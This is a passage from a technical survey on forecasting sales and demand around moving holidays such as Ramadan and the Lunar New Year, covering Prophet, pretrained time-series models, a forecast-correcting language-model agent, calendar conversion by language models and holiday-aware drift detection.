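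Some holiday lists label the calculated dates of future Islamic feasts "estimated" until the authorities confirm them. Prophet identifies holidays by name, so if past dates appear as "Eid al-Fitr" and the next one as "Eid al-Fitr (estimated)", it treats them as different holidays. The new name has no past occurrences, so n = 0 in the shrinkage formula and the predicted effect is zero. Removing the label before fitting the model prevents this.

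Regional differences are another source of error. R-universe's *Package 'prophet'* states that the program's built-in holidays can cover only one country at a time. A company that sells in several countries can combine them in a weighted holiday regressor:

H(t) = sum of each country's share of sales × (t is a holiday there)

For a chain with 60% of its sales in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Jordan, the holiday variable H was 0.6 on 18 February 2026, when only Saudi Arabia had begun Ramadan, and 1 the next day, when Jordan began too. This weighting assumes that Ramadan's effect on sales is equally strong in both countries. Separate forecasts for each country avoid that assumption, but each is based on less data.

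Holiday lists may also omit the weekend days that China turns into workdays in exchange for a longer holiday break. Forecasters can treat such a Saturday as an ordinary weekday, just as they can treat a holiday as a Sunday.

### The cost of a date one day off

Giving a model the wrong date for a one-day festival can cause a larger forecast error than giving it no date. The table shows the total error if the festival lowers sales by 150 lunches, and the same calculation for a 30-day fast that the forecast shifts by one day.

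| | One-day festival | 30-day fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the holiday | 150 | 4,500 |
| Use a date one day off | 300 | 300 |
| Use the right date | 0 | 0 |

A wrong date causes two errors, one on the day the model expects the festival and another on the day it happens. Including a one-day festival therefore reduces the expected error only if the date is more likely than not to be right. In Saudi Arabia, Eid al-Fitr fell on the calculated day in 22 of the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, so the expected error from using the calculated date is about 36 lunches, compared with 150 from ignoring the feast. If a firm used Saudi dates in a country that followed them only half the time, its forecasts would not improve for a one-day festival but would still improve greatly for Ramadan.

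An error in the historical dates affects forecasts for longer. If one of three past festivals is listed a day late, the falls on the listed days are 150, 150 and 0 lunches, and the model estimates an average fall of 100. Every later forecast for the festival will then be 50 lunches too high, even if the future date is correct. A three-day window captures the missing 50 but assigns it to the day before the festival. Once the authorities have announced the actual dates, these should therefore replace the calculated ones in the historical data.

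Taylor and Letham suggest that when every forecasting method has a large error on the same date, that day's value may be an outlier, which an analyst can remove. A holiday missing from the model's holiday list or entered on the wrong date would produce the same pattern, so the analyst should check the religious and official calendars before deleting anything.

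## What pretrained forecasting models and language-model agents do on holidays

An analyst has to fit Prophet or a similar program to each series, and this fitting estimates the holiday effect along with other numbers. The developers of a pretrained forecasting model train it once on a very large collection of series, and users apply it to their own data without refitting it. This is convenient for a company with thousands of products, but the model has no stored estimate of how far that company's sales fall in Ramadan. It has to infer the effect from the data supplied with each request.

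### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

The t0 models, which Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, describe in detail, work in a fairly typical way:

1. The user supplies a context window of up to 8,192 past values, together with any covariates.
2. The model rescales the values, so that lunches and megawatts are on a similar scale, and cuts them into patches of 32 consecutive values.
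3. A stack of layers combines each patch with earlier patches and with the covariates for the same period. Training has already fixed the numbers in these layers.
4. For each future step, the model outputs several quantiles, such as the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The middle quantile, the median, serves as the forecast.

Training uses the same task, predicting the next patch from the earlier ones. The smaller model, t0-alpha, learned from about 24 million series, of which only 3 million were unaltered real data. Some of the artificial series include an input that coincides with a closure or a spike, and others include decoy inputs with no effect. A model can therefore learn that a yes-or-no input sometimes marks a sharp drop, even if its training data never included Ramadan. It still needs evidence from the context window about how large the drop is in a given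 series.

### Why last year's holiday is outside the window

That evidence is often missing from hourly data. The longest context window that Chronos-2, a widely used pretrained model, accepts is 8,192 values:

8,192 / 24 = 341.3 days

An Islamic year has 354 or 355 days, and consecutive Easters are at least 350 days apart. The table shows where the window would begin for a forecast made at midnight at the start of each holiday in 2026.

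| Holiday in 2026 | Previous occurrence | Days between them | Window begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar New Year, 17 February | 29 January 2025 | 384 | 12 March 2025 |
| Eid al-Fitr, 20 March | 30 March 2025 | 355 | 12 April 2025 |
| Easter, 5 April | 20 April 2025 | 350 | 28 April 2025 |
| Diwali, 8 November | 20 October 2025 | 384 | 1 December 2025 |

Every previous occurrence is too old to be in the window. Ramadan is a partial exception because it lasts a month. A forecast for 18 February 2026, the first day of the fast in Saudi Arabia, would use a window that starts on 13 March 2025 and contains the last 16 days of the previous fast. By 7 March 2026 those days have dropped out, but the window contains 17 days of the current fast. The window never contains the start of the previous Ramadan, so the model has no example of the change from ordinary days to fasting days.

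A limit of 8,192 values covers only 85 days of quarter-hourly readings but more than 22 years of daily ones.

### Four pretrained models on public holidays

Kreusel and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, measured how much calendar inputs help. They tested the pretrained models Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and Google's TimesFM-3, along with the simple baselines described earlier. At every midnight in a test year, each model forecast the next 24 hours using 8,192 hours of past data. As far as the researchers know, none of the nine datasets was in any model's training data.

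They ran each model without calendar inputs and then with the hour, the weekday and public holidays, which they encoded as numbers in seven ways. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) without these inputs and with the encoding that worked best on holidays.

| | Holidays, no inputs | Holidays, best encoding | Other days, no inputs | Other days, same encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
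| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Without calendar inputs, the four pretrained models' errors were about three to four times as large on holidays as on other days. All four did worse on holidays than the simple average that counted holidays as Sundays, which had a MASE of 1.54.

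Even TimesFM-3, which had the best result with a scaled error of 1.00, was about as inaccurate on holidays as a simple forecast that repeats the previous week's values is in a typical week. Its error was more than 60% larger on holidays than on other days.

Choosing an encoding by its average error over the year can also lead to worse forecasts on holidays. For TimesFM-3, the encoding with the lowest error over all days had a holiday MASE of 1.31. Another encoding had a holiday MASE of 1.00, and its error over the year was only 0.2% higher.

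### Why the form of the input mattered

All seven encodings contained the same calendar information. Three of them used a yes-or-no variable for holidays and represented the hour and weekday in one of these forms:

- two plain numbers, from 0 to 23 and from 0 to 6
- 31 separate yes-or-no variables
- points on a circle, which place 23:00 next to midnight

The other four used target encoding, which replaces a calendar category with the average past value in that category. If Z is the set of hours in the context window that belong to category x, and Y_t is the value in hour t, the encoded input is:

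T_x = (sum of Y_t over all hours t in Z) / (number of hours in Z)

Suppose the lunch supplier sold an average of 50 lunches on past holidays and 200 on ordinary days. A yes-or-no variable would be 1 on the next holiday, and the model would have to learn from the context window that a 1 means about 150 fewer lunches. With target encoding, the input would be 50, which is already a rough forecast.

How the calendar inputs were encoded made a large difference on holidays. TiRex-2 had a MASE of 1.23 with the best encoding and 2.26 with the worst, which was worse than using no calendar inputs. TabPFN-TS-3 had the smallest gap, but its error was still 44% larger with the worst encoding than with the best. On other days, the gap was under 10% for every model.

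No single encoding suited all four models. Chronos-2 did best on holidays with two separate averages, one by hour and weekday and one by hour and holiday status. The same pair gave TiRex-2 a holiday MASE of 2.10. In a Madrid traffic example, the effects of the two averages on TiRex-2's forecast nearly cancelled out, so its holiday forecast was too high.

Kreusel and colleagues also gave each model the true future values as a covariate, to test how well it could use a perfect input. A model that copied this input would have had no error. TabPFN-TS-3 had a MASE of 0.03 and TimesFM-3 had 0.08, while Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had about 0.30. Chronos-2's error rose to 0.55 on holidays. Better holiday data would therefore not remove all of the error, because some models don't fully use the information they receive.

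Target encoding needs past cases, so if Z is empty, it has nothing to average. A repeat of the experiment used only 2,048 hours (85 days) of past data, which often include few holidays. The table shows the holiday MASE for two versions of target encoding.

| | Holidays as Sundays, 341 days | Holidays as Sundays, 85 days | Holidays as an eighth weekday, 341 days | Holidays as an eighth weekday, 85 days |
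|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.45 |

With the longer window, counting holidays as Sundays and counting them as an eighth weekday worked about equally well. With the shorter one, counting them as Sundays was clearly better for three of the four models, because even 85 days contain 12 Sundays, while the eighth weekday relies on past holidays alone.

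### Applying the results to Ramadan and the Lunar New Year

Six of the nine datasets come from places where some public holidays depend on the date of Easter. They cover road traffic in Madrid, water use in Alicante and four measures of electricity use in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The other three cover the subway in New York, buses in New York and bicycle hire in Washington, and neither city has a public holiday that follows a lunar calendar. Kreusel and colleagues report one average for all public holidays in each dataset, so the error for Good Friday or Easter Monday is unknown. None of the datasets comes from a place where Ramadan or the Lunar New Year is a major public event.

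The results also varied between datasets. For total electricity demand in the German control area, treating holidays as Sundays cut TimesFM-3's holiday MASE from 2.53 to 0.52. For New York's buses, no encoding brought the holiday MASE below 1.84, probably because a single holiday category covers both Christmas, when most workplaces close, and Columbus Day, when many stay open.

That problem would be worse for the Lunar New Year. A restaurant in Shanghai might serve 200 meals on an ordinary day and 260 on most public holidays, but only 20 on Lunar New Year's Day. With hourly data, the context window contains other public holidays but not the previous Lunar New Year. Target encoding would therefore supply an input of 260, which is further from the actual 20 than the ordinary level of 200 is.

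The Sunday rule, which gave three of the four models their best holiday results, does not suit Ramadan, because the fast lasts a month. But a model that makes a new forecast every midnight soon has several fasting days in its window. After a week or two it may forecast the fast quite well, even without a calendar, and then fail again at Eid. A firm that has to forecast the whole month in advance would not have this advantage.

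The study is strong evidence that pretrained models need calendar inputs on days when people's routines change, and that how those inputs are represented can matter as much as whether they are included. It does not reliably estimate the models' error during Ramadan or the Lunar New Year.

### When extra inputs make a forecast worse

Adding covariates can also do harm. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha on 30 forecasting tasks in which some covariates were known in advance, once with those inputs and once without them. The forecasts improved on 19 tasks and got worse on 11. (Kreusel and colleagues cite this result for the larger t0-beta, but the original report gives it for t0-alpha.)

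The inputs helped on average, raising the model's skill score from 36.7% to 43.0%. This score measures how far the model's error falls below that of a forecast that repeats the last season. The worst deterioration was 15%, on a quarter-hourly electricity series with weather inputs.

Adding calendar and other inputs had mixed results for retail forecasts. For a drugstore chain, supplying promotions, holidays and opening days reduced the error in daily sales forecasts by 43%. Much of this reduction may come from the opening days, since shops have no sales when they are closed. On another retail dataset, eight inputs covering prices, calendar events and food-stamp days changed the error by less than 2% in weekly and monthly forecasts. A one-day event affects weekly and monthly totals proportionally less than daily sales, which may be why the calendar inputs made so little difference.

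The timing of an input also matters. In forecasts of German electricity prices, the error roughly doubled when the researchers shifted two useful inputs, expected demand and expected wind and solar output, 16 hours out of line with the prices. Holiday inputs may behave differently, but the result suggests that t0-alpha would not by itself correct for a festival entered on the wrong date.

A fair test of a pretrained model also needs holidays that the model did not see in training. A public tutorial had compared such models on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria in late 2014, and that series was in the collection used to train t0-alpha and many of its competitors. Meyer and colleagues repeated the comparison on the last two months of 2024, which were not in the collection:

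| | Average error, 2014 | Average error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous day | 331 MW | 615 MW |
| t0-alpha | 144 MW | 380 MW |

The later period was harder for every method, but t0-alpha's error also rose relative to the simple forecast's, from 44% of it to 62%. This would be consistent with the model having memorised some of the 2014 data. A company that tests a pretrained model on old, publicly available data from Ramadan could also be testing it on data it has memorised.

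### An agent that revises ticket forecasts

Some companies keep the pretrained model and correct its output. Planners have long made such corrections by hand. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the travel company Trip.com used an agent to make them. An agent is a language model that can call other programs and act on their results over several steps. The researchers back-tested the system on daily ticket sales for one domestic air route in China.

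The data ran from January 2024 to May 2026. TimesFM produced the first forecast from past sales alone, and the agent then revised it. For comparison, the researchers fitted Prophet to the same history with holiday dates included. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) during each holiday.

| Holiday in 2026 | Forecast made from | TimesFM | Prophet | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
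| Spring Festival | 1 February | 263% | 156% | 33% |
| Spring Festival | 31 December | 242% | 168% | 30% |
| New Year | 31 December | 52% | 39% | 5% |
| Qingming | 31 December | 53% | 31% | 29% |
| Labour Day | 31 December | 103% | 38% | 12% |

Sales on this route collapse during the Spring Festival. TimesFM carried forward the level of the preceding weeks and forecast between 842 and 1,449 tickets a day (the company rescaled the figures to hide the true volumes). Prophet predicted a fall, but it was far too small. The agent's average error was also 88% smaller than TimesFM's when measured in tickets, so the agent's advantage does not depend on low sales inflating percentage errors.

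For the forecast made on 1 February, the agent proceeded as follows:

1. It called a holiday-lookup program, which matched the break of 15 to 23 February 2026 with that of 28 January to 4 February 2025.
2. It retrieved the sales for the earlier dates, which ranged from 347 to 523 a day.
3. It compared them with the TimesFM forecast and concluded that the forecast did not include the holiday.
4. It replaced the forecast for each day of the break with the 2025 figure for the corresponding day.
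5. It did the same for the six days before the break, when sales had already begun to fall in 2025.

The agent worked on a table with separate columns for past sales, the original forecast and the revised forecast, and it could change only the revised forecast. It could multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular dates. Software rejected changes to past sales, to the original forecast or to dates outside the forecast period. The agent's instructions also required it to give evidence and a confidence level for every edit, so a planner can check each change and undo it.

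These rules protect the data and leave a record, but they do not guarantee that an edit is the right size. The instructions tell the agent to look for implausible changes, which is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit.

The match between the two years was also imperfect. The break lasted eight days in 2025 and nine in 2026, so one day had no counterpart. The lookup program lined up the first days of the two breaks instead of the lunar dates, so it gave 15 February 2026, two days before the Lunar New Year, the sales of 28 January 2025, one day before that year's holiday.

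### What the agent added

Over the whole 126-day forecast, the agent's advantage over Prophet disappears on one measure. Its average error was 186 tickets a day, against 183 for Prophet, even though it did better on all four holidays. The published averages make it possible to separate the 20 holiday days from the rest:

| | Average error on holidays | Average error on other days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 558 | 204 |
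| Prophet | 342 | 153 |
| Agent | 85 | 205 |

On other days the agent was about as accurate as TimesFM, whose forecast it started from, and a third less accurate than Prophet. Applying similar holiday corrections to Prophet's forecast might therefore have worked better than either the agent or Prophet alone.

Liao and colleagues also did not report a test against the most informative baseline, a short program that uses a table of holiday dates to copy last year's sales from the matching days of the holiday. Such a program could make the agent's main correction without a language model. TimesFM, meanwhile, was given no holiday input. The results are good evidence for using the previous occurrence of the holiday, but weak evidence that an agent is needed to do it. An agent could be more useful when the relevant information is in text, such as a notice that changes the length of the break.

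The evidence on moving holidays comes from a single Spring Festival, since both of its rows in the table cover the same nine days. New Year and Labour Day have fixed dates, and Qingming follows the position of the Sun, so it stays in early April. On this route, the 2026 festival evidently resembled the 2025 one. If a snowstorm or a change in the law had made 2025 unusual, the agent would have copied the unusual figures.

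Once sales figures arrive, the system can also record how far the original forecast was wrong, and the agent can consult that record the next time. In a test on three ordinary weeks in January 2026, the stored records cut the error in the third week from 93 to 60 tickets a day but slightly increased it in the second. The agent would gain one such record a year for the Spring Festival.

### How well language models convert dates

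The agent got its dates from a program instead of the language model's memory. There was good reason to do so when researchers began to test date conversion systematically. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) asked six language models to convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and the Islamic, Hebrew, Chinese, Persian and Indian national calendars. A typical question gave today's date in one calendar and asked for the date ten days later in another. Some questions asked for the date of a festival, such as Chinese New Year, several years ahead.

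The models' average accuracy was 34.5%. They were less accurate on future dates than on past ones, and less accurate when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. Forecasters face both difficulties when they convert the Islamic date of an upcoming feast to its civil date.

Even the 34.5% figure may overstate how well models convert dates. About half of the question templates asked for a yes or no, and the correct answer was always yes, so a model that tended to agree would have scored well on those questions without converting anything.

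Miao and colleagues then compared several ways to improve the results:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.7% |
| OpenAI o1, a model that reasons at length before answering | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o writing code that calls a calendar program | 95.3% |

Most of the remaining errors in the last row came from code that failed to run or contained small mistakes. An error rate of nearly 5% is still high for a list of holiday dates, and reading the dates directly from a table avoids these coding errors.

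Part of the difficulty may come from how language models split text into short pieces called tokens. An unfamiliar date can break in unhelpful places. One model, for example, splits the Islamic month name Rajab into "Raj" and "ab". In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages, with some dates in Islamic or Chinese lunar form. Accuracy fell sharply for rarer calendar formats and for languages with little training text, such as Hausa. In those languages, the way a date was split was the stronger predictor of mistakes. The researchers withheld tools and worked examples, so the scores measure what the models could do unaided.

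*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that the leading models could do basic conversions to and from the Japanese calendar, but most models struggled with harder tasks. The Japanese calendar is easier than a lunar one because modern Japanese dates use Gregorian months and days and differ only in how they number the years. The study proposes but does not run a test that asks models which season Ramadan falls in for a given year.

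The models that Miao and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A calendar program is worth using regardless of those scores, because it costs little to run, gives the same answer every time and is easy to check. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about Islam that takes this approach, using fixed rules to convert dates with the Umm al-Qura calendar. Each answer includes a warning that the date depends on local sightings of the Moon and may vary by region.

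That warning would also apply to a language model that never made arithmetic mistakes. An agent that reads the announcements on the evening before the fast could still correct the next day's forecast, if it checks them separately for each country.

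## How to monitor a model through a holiday

A forecast can go wrong during a holiday even when the model has the right dates, so many companies keep checking a deployed model's data and errors. They often use a drift detector, a test that raises an alarm when the data or errors no longer match a reference period. During a moving holiday, a detector can raise an alarm at an expected change or miss a real problem that begins at the same time.

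### Testing inputs and testing errors

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, 2022) compares the two main groups of drift detectors, those that monitor the distribution of the data and those that monitor the model's error rate.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, monitors data. For each level x, it compares the share of reference values at or below x, F_ref(x), with the same share of recent values, F_new(x). The test statistic is the largest gap:

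D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

With n reference values and m recent ones, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level if D is greater than about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

Suppose the lunch supplier in Riyadh compares its model's input, the last seven days of sales, with a reference year that includes 30 fasting days. The limit is 1.36 × √(372 / 2,555) = 0.52. On the fifth day of the next Ramadan, five of the last seven days have sales of 50, compared with 30 of the 365 reference days. D is 0.71 − 0.08 = 0.63, so the test raises an alarm. The alarm continues until two days after the fast ends, although nothing unexpected has happened. Including a past Ramadan in the reference year does not help much, because it makes up only 8% of the days.

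A drift test based on a model's errors needs the actual outcomes. *DriftGAN* (Fellicious, Julka and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, the Drift Detection Method. It gives a warning when the error rate passes a lower limit and signals drift when the rate passes a higher one. The model then needs retraining on the data since the warning.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, use a limit that depends on the amount of data. They compare the share of wrong predictions in n_2 recent cases with the share in n_1 earlier cases, and declare a change if the increase is greater than:

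√(½ × (1/n_1 + 1/n_2) × ln(1/δ))

A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer, and they set it to 0.001. Suppose the lunch firm forecasts each day's sales by repeating those from the same weekday a week earlier, counts any error above 20% as wrong, and made no wrong forecasts in the 28 days before Ramadan. After three wrong forecasts the limit is 1.13, but the error rate can't rise by more than 1. After four the limit is 0.99 and the error rate has risen from 0 to 1, so the alarm sounds on the fourth day of the fast. Only three more days of wrong forecasts remain by then, because from the second week the forecast repeats fasting-day sales.

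Most detectors need a minimum amount of new data, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) points out, so some delay in detecting a change is normal. Tests on inputs avoid the wait for outcomes, which can take weeks in fraud detection, but they cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs look the same.

Some detectors raise alarms even when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with random samples from a dataset on adult incomes, so every alarm was false. One common measure, the Population Stability Index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. With 50 records a day it raised an alarm on all 30 days, but with 200 it did so on an average of 1.6 days. The KS test raised alarms on an average of less than half a day at every sample size. Singh also writes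 that a stricter limit, meant for testing many inputs at once, substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it. Real sales data would probably cause more false alarms than these random samples, which had no weekdays, seasons or holidays.

### China in January and February 2020

Turning off the detector during Ramadan stops the expected alarms but makes it easier to miss a real problem. If a rival opened on the first day of the fast and took half of the firm's customers, sales would fall to 25 lunches a day instead of 50. Staff who expected low sales might not notice until after Eid, when the firm sold 100 lunches a day instead of 200.

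China had a much larger overlap of this kind in 2020, when COVID-19 spread around the Lunar New Year on 25 January. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January and the public holiday ran from 24 January to 2 February, according to *Impact of Coronavirus Outbreak on NO2 Pollution*. Several cities in other provinces locked down on 2–4 February, as the holiday ended.

Many researchers looked for the effect of the COVID-19 lockdown in measurements of nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a gas that comes from vehicles, power plants and factories. NO2 falls around every Lunar New Year because factories close and traffic is lighter. *Impacts of COVID-19 control measures on tropospheric NO2* (2020) reports a drop of about 50% over eastern China in the ten days before the holiday, which it describes as larger than the effect of the epidemic controls.

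Shen, Hegglin and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling drivers of air pollutant and health risk changes*, separated the holiday from the lockdown in three steps:

1. They took a simulation of air pollution whose emissions data did not include the holiday, the lockdown or recent clean-air policies.
2. For cities across China, they calculated the percentage gap between measured and simulated NO2 around the 2020 New Year.
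3. They subtracted the average gap around the New Years of 2015 to 2019. They also subtracted the gap in the weeks before the holiday in 2018 to 2020, which they attributed to China's clean-air plan.

| | Days from New Year's Day | Change in NO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap in 2020 | −7 to +10 | −54.0% |
| Usual holiday effect | −7 to +10 | −26.7% |
| Clean-air plan | −21 to −8 | −15.7% |
| Remainder, attributed to the lockdown | −7 to +10 | −11.6% |
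| Later lockdown, without the clean-air plan | +11 to +42 | −34.7% |

By this calculation, attributing the whole gap to the lockdown would overestimate its effect during the holiday more than fourfold. But subtracting percentages assumes that the effects add together. If each cause instead removed a share of the NO2 that the others left, the lockdown's effect would be 1 − 0.46 / (0.733 × 0.843), or about 26%. The calculation also subtracts part of the clean-air plan's effect twice, because the usual holiday effect includes 2018 and 2019, when the plan was already in force. For both reasons, 11.6% is probably too low.

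*Abrupt declines in tropospheric nitrogen dioxide over China* (2020), which also allowed for the changing date of the New Year, estimated a 15% reduction from a province's lockdown and a 16% reduction from the announcement of the province's first case.

In Shen and colleagues' national averages, NO2 fell about as much as in earlier years until 31 January, six days after Lunar New Year's Day. The effect of the lockdown became visible only then, because NO2 did not recover rapidly as it usually does. A drift detector that compared each week with the week before would have raised an alarm at the normal drop in January. It could then have raised no alarm in early February, because NO2 stayed low when it should have risen.

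The break may have been detectable earlier in other data. *Satellite-based estimates of decline and rebound in China's CO2 emissions* (2020) dates the sharper fall in emissions to 20 January. It estimates that emissions of nitrogen oxides, the group of gases that includes NO2, fell by 58% between 1 January and Lunar New Year's Day in 2020, compared with 30% in 2019. These results are hard to reconcile with measurements from ground stations, although the stations measure concentrations rather than emissions. If the satellite estimates are right, a detector that allowed for the holiday could have raised an alarm more than a week earlier.

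### Comparing the same lunar days

The simplest remedy is to compare each day with the same lunar day in earlier years. *Spring Festival points the way to cleaner air in China* (2020) does this with several years of pollution data, counting the festival as day 0. Averaging across years reduces the influence of any one year's weather. The results include a small drop in NO2 around the Lantern Festival on day 14. In 2020, this kind of comparison would have shown that the recovery was missing.

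Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unfolding and modeling the recovery process after COVID lockdowns*, used a similar method for electricity consumption in Hangzhou, China. They divided each week's consumption in 2020 by that of the same week in 2019. This produced a false rise in early February 2020, because the festival had lowered consumption in the corresponding week of 2019. For the weeks around the festival, they therefore used 2019 figures from one week later. The festival had moved by 11 days, so this still left it four days out of line, which matching individual days would have avoided. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely remove the holiday's influence, because it affects different industries for different lengths of time.

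A forecaster also has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Suppose there are n past values for a lunar day, with standard deviation s. A new value is outside the usual 95% range if it differs from their average by more than:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The factor t is larger when there are fewer past values, because s is then less certain. The limit is 5.0 times s with three past occurrences, 3.0 times with five and 2.4 times with ten. If a company has data from only three New Years, a single day's figure can therefore reveal only very large breaks.

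### Monitoring the errors that remain

A forecaster can also remove the expected holiday effect and monitor what is left:

r_t = Y_t − forecast for day t, including the holiday

If the model handles the holiday well, r_t should stay close to zero, but the alarm limit must allow for year-to-year changes in the holiday's effect. Suppose the lunch firm forecasts 50 lunches a day during Ramadan but sells an average of 35 in the first week. Daily sales vary by about 10 lunches, and the average effect of Ramadan varies by about 15 from year to year.

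- If the firm considers only daily variation, the typical error in a weekly average is 10 / √7 = 3.8 lunches. The shortfall of 15 is about four times that, so the firm would raise an alarm.
- With both kinds of variation, the typical error is √(15² + 10²/7) = 15.5 lunches. The shortfall is then quite ordinary.

The firm can detect a smaller problem if it begins during the fast. Suppose average sales fall from 35 lunches in the first week to 15 in the second. Both weeks share that year's unusual Ramadan effect, so the effect cancels out when the firm compares them. The typical difference between two weekly averages is 10 × √(2/7) = 5.3, and a fall of 20 is nearly four times that. This comparison assumes that Ramadan normally has the same effect in both weeks, which the firm can check using earlier years.

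Monitoring forecast errors through a holiday depends on a good holiday model. If the model has the wrong date, or estimates the holiday's effect from an unusual year, the detector will raise an alarm even if customers behave normally. The alarm is still useful because the forecast is wrong, but staff need to check the calendar before they look for a change in the market.

### Context-aware drift detection

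A more general test compares new data only with past data from similar conditions, which *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) calls the context. The paper's example is a program that classifies photographs of animals. If a batch of night-time photographs contains only wolves and owls, the test should not raise an alarm, even though the reference data also include daytime animals. It should raise one if owls appear in a daytime batch.

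If S is the quantity to monitor, the test's null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject, is:

P_ref(S | C = c) = P_new(S | C = c), for every context c that can occur in the new data

For the lunch firm, S could be daily sales and C the calendar state. A larger share of fasting days would then not trigger an alarm, but a change in sales on those days could.

The test works as follows:

1. It sets aside some of the contexts in the new data, such as a quarter of them.
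2. For each of these, it measures the distance between past and new values of S, giving most weight to cases with similar contexts.
3. It averages these distances.
4. It estimates how likely a case with each context is to belong to the new data, and uses these probabilities to relabel cases at random as past or new. It then repeats the calculation many times.
5. If few of the relabelled datasets have an average distance as large as the real one, it raises an alarm.

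In simulations where only the mix of contexts changed, the context-aware test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended level, while an ordinary two-sample test raised far too many false alarms. The context-aware test also detected real changes better than a simpler method that selected past cases with a similar mix of contexts. In an experiment with photographs in six broad classes, it detected changes in one or two classes better than the ordinary test did, and the two performed about equally well when three or more classes changed. Cobb and Van Looveren did not test it on holidays.

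The method requires every context in the new data to have some chance of appearing in the reference data. If the reference data contain no Ramadan, the test has nothing to compare a fasting day with. If they contain only a few similar days, the method gives each of them more weight, so the next Ramadan could be judged against a single unusual one.

Hourly data can hide this problem, because hundreds of readings may all come from one Ramadan. The test assumes that cases are independent given their contexts, so it could flag normal variation between years as drift.

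The choice of context can also hide a real break. If an analyst in early 2020 had used traffic volume as the context for NO2, the test would have treated much of the lockdown's effect as an acceptable change in traffic. The calendar date is a safer context because an epidemic cannot change it.

### Recognising a pattern that returns

Besides raising an alarm, some systems recognise a pattern from the past and reuse what they learned then. This approach seems well suited to recurring shifts such as holidays.

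DriftGAN trains a neural network to identify which earlier period each new input resembles. If a whole batch resembles the same earlier period, the system adds data from that period when it retrains the prediction model. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) describes SimReuse, a tool that stores whole models. SimReuse predicts what the next stretch of data will look like, finds the most similar past stretch and uses the model trained on it.

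Two methods from 2025 also store past patterns. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC*, by Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, keeps representative points from earlier data and reuses them when new data fall in a similar region. *Continuous Evolution Pool*, by Zhan, Jin and colleagues, keeps several forecasting models, each labelled with the mean and spread of the data it handles. Wu and colleagues' 2026 method stores labelled examples as input for a pretrained model.

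| | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fellicious and colleagues | Eight classification datasets | More accurate than the best earlier method on five, less accurate on three |
| Majidi and colleagues | Five time series | Accuracy similar to regular retraining at an eighth of the cost |
| Arostegi and colleagues | Nine data streams with an earlier pattern added at the end | Average error of 4.5%, against 9.9% without the memory |
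| Zhan and colleagues | Eight time series with seven types of model | Lower error in 47 of 56 comparisons, by 3.5% on average across all of them |
| Wu and colleagues | 29 real data streams | Accuracy of 83.8%, against 83.3% when using only recent examples |

None of the five studies reports results for a moving holiday. Some of the data, such as the Indian share prices from 2008 to 2020 that Majidi and colleagues used, must include one, but the published results do not separate holidays from other days. Two of their five datasets cover only 2020, so no annual holiday recurs in them.

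The results also give mixed support for reuse. DriftGAN beat the best earlier method by at most 2.4 percentage points, and where it did worse, it trailed by 6 to 12 points. On airline data it did better without detecting any drift, so that gain cannot have come from recognising an old pattern. SimReuse saved only about 12% compared with retraining after every detected change. Arostegi and colleagues report larger gains, but they inserted the recurrences themselves and excluded streams in which the old pattern would have been ambiguous.

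Wu and colleagues' controlled tests show that stored examples help most when an old pattern is slow to relearn. Just after an old pattern returned, a model using only recent examples was right 17% to 51% of the time, compared with at least 99% for one given examples from the pattern's earlier appearance. But discarding the outdated examples after a detected change was enough alone to raise accuracy to between 81% and 88%. On the real data, a longer window of recent examples used less computation and was more accurate than the new method on 21 of the 29 streams.

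These systems can also delete what they learned from an annual holiday before it returns. Zhan and colleagues' method deletes a model once its idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made. A model that made one forecast a day during a 30-day Ramadan would be deleted after 45 idle days, about 280 days before the next fast. Keeping it would require a limit of about 11 instead of 1.5, and a model for a one-day festival would need a limit above 350. Zhan and colleagues suggest moving deleted models to disk storage, which would be cheap for a company with a few holidays. Wu and colleagues' system keeps at most 12 sets of examples and deletes the least recently used, so it could easily delete a holiday's set before the next year.

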